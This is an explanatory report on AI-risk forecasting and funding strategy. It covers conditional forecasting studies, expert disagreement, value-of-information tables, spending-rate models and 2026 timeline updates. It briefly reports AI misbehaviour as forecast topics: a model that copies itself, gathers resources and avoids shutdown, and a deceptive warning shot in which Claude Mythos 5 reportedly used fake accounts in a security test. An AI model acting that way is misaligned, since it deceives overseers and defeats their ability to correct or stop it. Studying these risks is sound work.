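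The samples are too small for the exact order to mean much, and no two questions differed significantly in either group. One superforecaster thought there was only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, but that if it did, the risk of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. That answer alone scored 25%, while the other seven answers averaged about 0.5%. If that person had given a more typical answer, the new questions would still be about six times as informative as the platform ones.

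The evidence for an advantage over platform questions also comes entirely from the superforecasters. The experts rated only two platform questions, and one came third out of 13. The quick first round also predicted the experts' views poorly. A question picked at random from the bottom half of that round came second among the experts' 2030 questions, so some of the 62 that never received a full rating may be better than those that did.

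People can learn much more from several answers together than from one. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of four of their top questions. If all four events happened, their estimate of the risk would be about 11 times as high, and if none did, it would fall by about 70%.

The process was expensive, but AI could make the early stages cheaper. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a very small contest in 2023 in which people rated questions without knowing who or what had written them. Questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than questions written by people. Current models are far more capable, so a funder could probably generate hundreds of candidate questions at almost no cost and save its experts' time for judging them.

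### Two groups that still disagreed

In April and May 2023, the institute also brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. They read, argued online and held video calls in pairs, for a median of 31 hours among the worried group and 80 among the sceptics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

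| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| At the end | 20% | 0.12% |

Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

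The participants then looked for short-term questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold after such a finding, to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of it. The median worried participant thought the finding 25% likely and would hardly change their estimate either way.

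Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question that would bring them much closer, since otherwise they would already disagree less, but this doesn't follow if they disagree about the answer to that question. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice thinks such growth is 1% likely and Bob 44%, so waiting until 2030 would resolve almost all of their disagreement.

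The real groups disagreed about longer-term developments. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They gave similar chances of AI doing severe harm within the next thousand years, 40% and 30% respectively. Questions that resolve by 2030 could settle little of this disagreement.

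Some popular topics were nearly useless for explaining the disagreement. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from finding out whether US economic growth averaged over 4% until 2030, or whether the government required tests of AI models before release. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk. Researchers can't study that directly, but they can ask superforecasters what would change their minds.

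A reader of the institute's summary argued that if people with excellent forecasting records aren't persuaded by an argument, it is probably a bad one. The strength of this evidence depends on how well those people predict AI. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to the earlier tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then happened. Like their forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad, this is stronger evidence against their judgment about the speed of AI progress than against their judgment about extinction.

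### Do people change their minds as they predict?

Both studies depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about escalating warning shots, meaning AI incidents that kill growing numbers of people. If this happened, the worried group's median estimate of the risk rose to 37% in a version meant to take ten minutes, but fell to 17% in a more carefully worded version that people spent about an hour on. Warning shots are evidence that AI is dangerous, but they may also frighten governments into acting. When a reader raised this point about the interviews study, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the samples were tiny and that people might expect a better response to deaths than to AI shutting people out of services.

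Most of the short-term questions don't resolve until 2030, so nobody can yet check these predictions properly, but one question may already have an answer. McCaslin and colleagues asked whether there would be a "deceptive AI warning shot" by 2030. One event that would count is a leading AI company publicly reporting that one of its best models behaved deceptively. Claude Mythos 5's use of fake accounts during a security test in 2026 arguably qualifies. The superforecasters had given the question a 32% chance of resolving positively, and said they would then roughly triple their estimates of the risk on average. They may well have had something worse in mind, and a question worded this loosely can resolve positively without providing the information people wanted from it.

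### Changing a belief without changing a decision

One sceptic in the collaboration wrote that policy should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. On this view, a study that showed which figure was right would be extremely informative by the institute's measure but would have no value for deciding policy.

Suppose a funder must choose between two grants. One supports alignment research, which would take many years to produce results. The other pays for emergency controls that companies could install within a year, such as systems for detecting and shutting down a dangerous model. The next table gives invented figures for the good each grant would do per dollar in four equally likely situations. To keep the example simple, the risk doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives.

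| Alignment is | Transformative AI arrives | Risk of catastrophe | Alignment research | Emergency controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable | Early | 2% | 2 | 6 |
| Manageable | Late | 2% | 12 | 4 |
| Very hard | Early | 18% | 4 | 10 |
| Very hard | Late | 18% | 18 | 10 |
| Average | | 10% | 9 | 7.5 |

Without more information, the funder should choose alignment research. Learning how hard alignment is would move its estimate of the risk from 10% to either 2% or 18%. That shift scores about 12% of the maximum, twice the superforecasters' score for their best question. But research is the better grant in both cases, by 7 to 5 if alignment is manageable and by 11 to 10 if it is very hard, so the answer has no value for this decision.

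Learning when transformative AI will arrive would score zero on the institute's measure because it would leave the estimated risk at 10%. But the funder would choose controls if AI were arriving early, doing 8 units of good per dollar instead of 3, and alignment research if it were arriving late, doing 15 instead of 7. Knowing the answer would raise the average good done from 9 units per dollar to 11.5. For a funder with $10 million to spend, that is worth as much as another $2.8 million for alignment research.

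The result depends on the funder's options as well as the facts about AI risk. Suppose controls did 14 units of good rather than 10 when alignment is very hard and AI arrives early. The funder would then switch to controls if it learned that alignment is very hard, and learning how hard alignment is would be worth 0.5 units per dollar. It would be worth the same if the original table had a third option, such as mosquito nets at 8 units per dollar, because the funder would switch to nets if it learned that alignment is manageable. So knowing the overall level of risk matters more to a donor choosing between AI and other causes than to one who has already settled on AI.

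CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* objects to describing this sort of uncertainty with single probabilities, because most of it comes from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on up to three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. A funder that can give only a range for the chance of early arrival can still use the table. Controls become the better grant once that chance passes about 62%, so a funder whose range is 20% to 60% should choose research without trying to narrow the range.

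### From the table to a list of research questions

1. List the grants that the funder could really make in its next round, including what it would do by default.
2. Ask the people who know these grants best what would make them move the money. This replaces the institute's question about what would raise their estimate of the risk.
3. Put the most important answers into a table like the one above, with a probability for each row and a value for each grant.
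4. For each uncertainty, calculate how much better the funder would do if it knew the answer before choosing. Try pairs as well, since two answers can be useless separately but valuable together.
5. Change each value in the table to the lowest and highest plausible figure. If the best grant changes, add a question about that value to the list.
6. Find the point at which the funder would switch, and write the question around it.
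7. Reduce each answer's value to allow for errors in the study and for how soon the answer will go out of date. Then subtract the study's cost and drop any question that nobody can answer before the money has to go out.
8. Record which answer would lead to which grant.

In the example, the timing of transformative AI goes to the top of the list, and the difficulty of alignment drops off it unless the funder would also consider nets. Step 5 adds a question about how much good alignment research does when alignment is manageable and AI arrives late. If the true figure were 5 rather than 12, controls would be the better grant on average.

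Step 6 turns "when will transformative AI arrive?" into the narrower question of whether the chance of early arrival is above 62%. A long report that raised the funder's estimate from 50% to 60% would be interesting but wouldn't change the grant.

Step 7 can shorten the list considerably. If a study of arrival dates would give the right answer 75% of the time, its value falls from $2.8 million to about $1 million. If it would be right less than about 62% of the time, it is worth nothing to this funder.

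The same test could change the ranking of the institute's own questions. A finding that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise the median worried participant's estimate of the risk only from about 23% to 25%. But if the finding also convinced a funder in that group that transformative AI would arrive early, the funder could have good reason to move money from long-term research to emergency controls.

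## Research or direct action as transformative AI approaches

Even a question that would change a funder's decision may not be worth studying if there is little time left to use the answer. Suppose a funder spends the same amount every year and has T years left before transformative AI arrives, after which its grants no longer matter. If it spends the whole first year's budget on research, the research must make spending in the remaining T − 1 years more effective by more than 1/(T − 1) to more than make up for the lost year of grants. That threshold is 11% with ten years left, 50% with three and 100% with two.

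Most studies cost much less than a year's budget. If research takes only a tenth of the first year's money, the improvement needs to be only a tenth as large, or 1.1% with ten years left and 5% with three. In general, if a study costs a share c of one year's spending and its results arrive after k years, the improvement g has to satisfy

$$g > \frac{c}{T-k}$$

When time is short, how long a study takes can matter more than how much it costs. With five years left, a one-year study that costs a tenth of a year's spending must make later spending 2.5% more effective to break even. Doubling the study's cost raises that threshold to 5%, but taking four years at the original cost raises it to 10%.

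### When the date is uncertain

No funder knows T, but a funder can replace T − k with the average number of years of spending that would follow the result, counting zero if AI arrives before the result. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in 18. A one-year study leaves either one year or 17, an average of nine, so the funder needs the same improvement as if AI were certain to arrive in ten years. A three-year study leaves either zero years or 15, an average of 7.5, which is slightly more than the seven years left if AI were certain to arrive in ten.

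A funder should therefore use the mean forecast date for transformative AI rather than the median. Forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the median, so a funder that uses the median will tend to do too little research.

However, using the average time left overstates a study's value if its finding is most useful when AI arrives early. In the earlier choice between alignment research and emergency controls, learning the arrival date raised the average good done from 9 units per dollar to 11.5, entirely because the funder could switch to controls when arrival was early. Suppose early means three years and late means 15. After a one-year study, the funder has eight years left on average, which suggests a gain of 8 × 2.5 = 20 units for each dollar of annual spending. But switching gains 5 units per dollar only if arrival is early, which has a probability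 of 0.5 and leaves just two years after the study, so the true gain is 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 5 units. This would easily justify giving up a tenth of a year of direct work, but not a whole year, which is worth 9 units.

### What waiting keeps open, and what it closes

Research usually delays action, and the delay can itself be valuable. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice should meet a higher standard when its effects will become clearer later, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Their example was building on a natural area, which can be postponed but not reversed. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping the choice open.

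Suppose a proposed AI law has a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of good a year for ten years, and a 40% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. A year's study would show which.

| What the government does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Passes the law now and can never repeal it | 2.0 |
| Studies it for a year and passes it only if it is good | 5.4 |
| Passes it now, studies it, and repeals it if it is harmful | 5.6 |

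If the government can't repeal the law, waiting is much better. If it can, acting immediately is slightly better, because the government learns the same thing either way and expects some benefit in the meantime.

Waiting also closes off some options. A parliamentary majority can disappear, or a company can build its next model on a design that is hard to make safe. If there is a 63% chance that the law can no longer pass after a year, waiting is worth only 2.0, the same as passing an irreversible law today. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore favours waiting only when acting closes off more than waiting does.

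### Ord's case for doing direct work later

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on existential risk. His main reason for waiting, which he called nearsightedness, was that people see distant threats poorly. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI might later find that another risk mattered more, that policy would have helped more than technical research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

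He set four reasons for acting early against this:

- **Course setting.** The sooner people notice that they are working on the wrong thing, the more of their effort they can redirect.
- **Self-improvement.** Training, better management and political influence help for longer if people acquire them sooner.
- **Growth.** Money can earn a return, and one hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later.
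- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that people must finish in order, so extra staff can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this reason.

He thought research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He recommended more work on growth or direction for the next decade, and more direct work in the decades after. He allowed for some early technical research, but mainly because it would help to set a course, win academic respect or attract supporters.

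The essay took its dates from a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. Those dates were then 25 to 35 years away. Much shorter forecasts are now common, and if the shortest are right, the stage that Ord set aside for direct work will last only a few years.

Shorter forecasts weaken the case for growing the movement most. A movement that grows by 30% a year is about 14 times as large after ten years but only 2.2 times as large after three. Shorter forecasts strengthen the case for research that must be done in sequence, since work that needs five years should already have started. Ord's advice to build up money, skills and influence has held up better, because these are useful whichever risk turns out to matter. When the Effective Altruism Forum highlighted the essay again in 2026, one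 reader thought the community was still short of talent and power, and had repeatedly diverted resources from things that were helping it grow.

His schedule also ended in about 2024. Someone who accepts all of it, and still expects transformative AI around 2040, should now be doing more direct work than before.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median for transformative AI was now 2038, with an 80% chance that it would arrive between three and 100 years after he wrote. He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and that the experts' own ranges are wide. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening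 by then and a 10% chance of it happening after 2050.

So Ord recommends a mixed portfolio. He thinks governments and universities should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may focus on it too much. They risk neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as starting new research fields, founding organisations and building careers in government.

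He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He saw about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have much effect should still choose it about half the time, even allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first, because the best option is often several times as good as the second-best.

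The case for preparing for AI to arrive early is that this work may have more influence. If AI arrives within a few years, the companies and governments involved will be much the same as today's, so plans can be specific. Few people are working on the problem yet, and a hurried transition is probably more dangerous. Work that prepares for early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. Ord agrees that direct work is more valuable now because the problem is neglected, and says this can matter more than the risk that a project finishes too late.

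To be worth choosing over a quick project, a five-year project would have to do more good if AI came late. The next table shows how many times as much. The last column assumes that the quick project does three times as much good if AI comes early as it does if AI comes late.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Quick project does equal good either way | Quick project does three times as much good if AI comes early |
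|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 |

With Ord's 20%, five-year projects can often meet the requirement, even if work aimed at an early arrival of transformative AI has extra leverage, but hardly any can at 80%. The two sides could therefore agree about leverage and still recommend different work because they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

### The forecasts of November 2026

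The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts several times within a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. About three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

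A much larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028. On that forecast, Ord's book would keep at most 35% to 65% of its value, even if such AI had no chance of arriving between 2028 and publication.

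Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigation lasted 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation.

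A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the steps:

1. Progress comes from using more computing power and from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times.
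3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the figure of ten. But that figure depends on the assumptions in each step, and Cotra says it could be substantially higher or lower.

METR's estimate is also uncertain, with an overall range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the main reason for the new forecasts.

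Lifland and colleagues' other methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, although at least one of these methods also relied on Anthropic's own figures. A funder should take arrival within two or three years much more seriously than it would have in March. It should also expect to revise its forecast again, since this group moved its own both earlier and later within a year.

### Models of how fast to spend

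A funder also has to decide how quickly to spend its money as a whole. Suppose each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, and each year brings a fixed chance h that it becomes too late to help. If the funder discounts the future at a rate δ for other reasons, the best share of its remaining money to spend each year is

$$1-(1-h)(1-\delta)$$

With δ at 2%, the funder should spend about 7% a year if h is 5%, 22% if h is 20%, and 51% if h is 50%. The return on its investments doesn't change these rates. A higher return means more money to spend later, but each later dollar then does less good, and under this assumption the two effects cancel.

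Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model. A single funder spends on technical safety research and on influence over AI developers, which together determine how prepared the world is. (Their safety research counts as direct work in the T-year model, which uses "research" for work that helps funders choose.) The funder tries to maximise

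$$U=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-\delta t}\,dt$$

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that things go well if it does. Q follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The table gives the best average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Two cells contain ranges because different passages give different figures.

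| Making AGI safe is | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Of medium difficulty | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Difficulty has opposite effects in the first column and the other two. If safety is hard and AGI is decades away, the funder is on the flat early part of the curve and should save until it can afford to reach the steep part. If AGI is close, saving makes little sense.

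Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% a year. Their best schedules were generally 5% to 15% better than spending only the returns on capital, so a moderate error in the rate would not be disastrous. In their model, the funder should spend faster if it discounts the future more, if returns to spending diminish more slowly, or if it has more money or expects its money to grow faster. They also found that funders should spend faster beforehand if there will be a "fire alarm", a period in which they know that AGI is about to arrive. That result deserves less trust, because the value of spending after the alarm seems to depend on the units used for money.

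The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, some of which Cook chose after about five minutes' thought. Cook's estimate that effective altruism's capital was growing 21% a year is out of date. More than half of the total he used was Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, and Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after the model came out. Less money and slower growth would both lower the recommended spending rate, while earlier arrival of transformative AI would raise it. The model also leaves out the risk that saved money disappears, and that risk is another reason to spend sooner.

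Another input understates nearsightedness. Cook guesses that 1% to 30% of research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. The calculation spreads this loss over 38 years, but 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, the guess implies that research loses 4% to 15% of its value each year, while the model uses 3%. At 15%, a result would keep about 60% of its value after three years and 20% after ten.

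In a different model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI is likely to arrive early. Its author says the model isn't correct. The two models differ too much for a funder to use them to choose a specific rate, though in both the recommended rate is higher if AGI is closer.

A later extension of Cook and Corlouer's model estimates the value of knowing when AGI will arrive. If a funder goes from near certainty in a median of 2039 to near certainty in a median of 2027, and changes its spending to match, the expected result improves by 35% to 40%. The reverse change improves it by about 20%. But going from 40% to 60% confidence in the 2027 median improves it very little. By this measure, another forecasting study is worth paying for only if it might drastically change the funder's view.

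### Whether to leave strategy to AI

Faster progress in AI leaves less time to use a finding, but it could also make findings much cheaper. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast, a year-long study takes about five weeks. Suppose the study would have used the whole first year's budget, with two years left. If its cost also falls by 90%, it needs to make later spending only about 5% more effective to break even, rather than 100%. This is an argument for postponing strategic research, meaning research into which risks matter most and what to do about them.

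*Which questions can't we punt?* proposes dividing research questions by when people will need the answers. It recommends that human researchers concentrate on the early part of the transition to advanced AI, which they understand better and can influence in ways that nobody can later. They would mostly leave questions about the later stages to the much larger AI workforce that will exist by then. The essay still recommends a low-effort first attempt at most questions, in case leaving them turns out to be a mistake.

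*Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025) argues that people can't always delegate these challenges to future AI systems, and that some useful preparation has to happen now. A law, an international agreement or a custom for how people treat AI systems could last long after AI has shown that it was a bad idea. A reader objects that the paper assumes people will be able to control superintelligent AI. This objection applies more strongly to waiting, because strategic advice from an AI that nobody can trust would be worth little, even if it were easy to get.

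The value of answering a question now depends on the decisions people will make before AI could answer it. Suppose human researchers can answer a question within a year for a tenth of a funder's annual spending, and the answer makes the funder's later spending 10% more effective. AI will eventually answer the same question for almost nothing.

| When AI answers the question | Benefit of answering it now, as a share of one year's spending | Benefit divided by cost |
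|---|---|---|
| After one year | 0% | 0 |
| After two years | 10% | 1 |
| After five years | 40% | 4 |
| After two years, but the funder commits ten years' money in the meantime | 100% | 10 |

The last row shows why a funder may need to answer an easy question today, even if a deep one can wait. The funder has to know which long commitments it will make, but it doesn't need to know much about what future AI will be able to do.

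Uncertainty about how much research AI will do later weakens the argument for waiting. A comment on *Which questions can’t we punt?* considers a question with a 50% chance of receiving over 100 times as much work from AI later, and a 50% chance of receiving hardly any extra. The extra work might not come in time if AI improves more slowly at that kind of thinking, or if people need the answer sooner than they expected. The value of working on the question now therefore falls by only about half. If the best questions are ten times as valuable as the average one, a question can often lose half its value and still be a priority.

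METR's evidence also suggests that AI will not speed up all research equally. The clearest gains so far are on tasks with definite answers, which strategic questions seldom have. It may therefore make more sense to leave a technical safety experiment with an automatic test of success for AI than a judgement about which law to support. This partly reverses Ord's original order, in which people would set the course first and do the technical work themselves later. Outside researchers may also get less help from AI than AI companies do, because the companies have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power to run them.

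Funders can also pay to make AI better at strategy. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests building benchmarks for strategic reasoning, collecting training data from human researchers, and writing software that helps AI systems do the work. If $1 million of this work let AI answer many questions well six months sooner, it could be worth more than a human answer to any one of them. But the benchmarks need some questions whose answers people already trust, which is another reason to continue some human research.

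### Whether governments should wait for evidence

Governments face a similar choice, made harder because companies hold much of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by international experts, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the damage.

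The nearsightedness Ord describes is a good reason for waiting. Rules written for today's models and companies may be a poor fit by 2035, and some could make matters worse. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of American export controls on advanced chips. These may preserve an American lead if transformative AI arrives soon, but if it arrives in 2035, they may have encouraged China to build a stronger chip industry of its own. A government relying on the AI Futures Project's forecasts would also have received contradictory advice in December 2025 and November 2026.

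The reply is that the uncertainty may last until the events themselves. Ord compares a minister who picks a comfortable forecast to a mayor who carries on as normal after hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. He expects governments to have time only for their bluntest responses once the evidence is clear. Lifland and colleagues go much further, calling for an urgent pause or a substantial slowdown because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

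In the earlier example of a law, the choice between acting and waiting depends heavily on how likely a disaster is. Suppose the government can't repeal the law, so waiting a year is worth 5.4 units and acting now is worth 2.0. Suppose also that a disaster during that year would mean a loss of 200 units, and that the law would halve its probability. Acting now is then better if the chance of a disaster that year is above 3.4%. People who disagree about whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10% will therefore disagree about waiting, and a year's study of current models may do little to settle the disagreement.

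The dilemma is much less severe for reversible rules that produce evidence. Requirements to report serious incidents, or to give independent evaluators access to unreleased models, impose some burdens but close off few options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would take months rather than years and could show whether the redacted evidence supports faster action. It would also carry some risk, since a leak could help Anthropic's competitors.

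Governments could also agree in advance on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold, which is met when progress runs at twice its earlier pace and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it, while the company was still saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. A government that relies on such a trigger should therefore decide beforehand who judges whether it has been met and which data they can see.

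Even with these measures, the only effective rule will in some cases be costly and hard to reverse. A government then has to compare the chance that the rule is wrong with the chance that waiting will make it too late to adopt, and more evidence about AI will not always make that comparison easier.

### What still pays at two, five and fifteen years

The table applies the formula from the start of the section to four kinds of research, using invented but plausible costs. Each percentage is the improvement in later spending that would justify the research. The final column is for a funder that thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in two, five or 15 years.

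| Research | Cost, as a share of one year's spending | Time to results | 2 years left | 5 years left | 15 years left | One-third chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing experts and checking existing studies | 2% | 1 month | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Testing a safety method on current models | 10% | 6 months | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Following up the effects of past grants | 30% | 3 years | Never | 15% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
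| Building a new research field | 100% | 7 years | Never | Never | 13% | 38% |

If transformative AI is two years away, a funder should pay only for research that will produce answers before its next large decision. This can include checking a grant's main assumption, testing a method on the models companies now use, or studying a bill parliament is about to vote on. It may also include work that makes AI useful for strategy, if that work produces results within months. The funder should stop paying for studies whose main benefit is to guide later studies.

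**With five years left**, the funder can add research that takes a year or two and would guide several rounds of grants, such as whether a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere. A three-year study has to be unusually informative to be worth funding. If AI could do the same study more cheaply in two years, the funder should go ahead now only if an important decision depends on the answer before then.

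**With 15 years left**, it can be worthwhile to do foundational research, build new fields, run long follow-up studies and train people for this work. Predictions about AI are least reliable this far ahead, so the funder should prefer work that would still be useful if AI developed in an unexpected way.

A funder that is unsure which of these applies should start with research that would be worthwhile even with two years left, because it is also worthwhile at the longer horizons. It can then fund a few slow projects whose expected benefits exceed the figures in the last column, and review them at fixed points. If a forecast changes as much as the AI Futures Project's did in November 2026, the funder should recalculate the table before approving another multi-year study.
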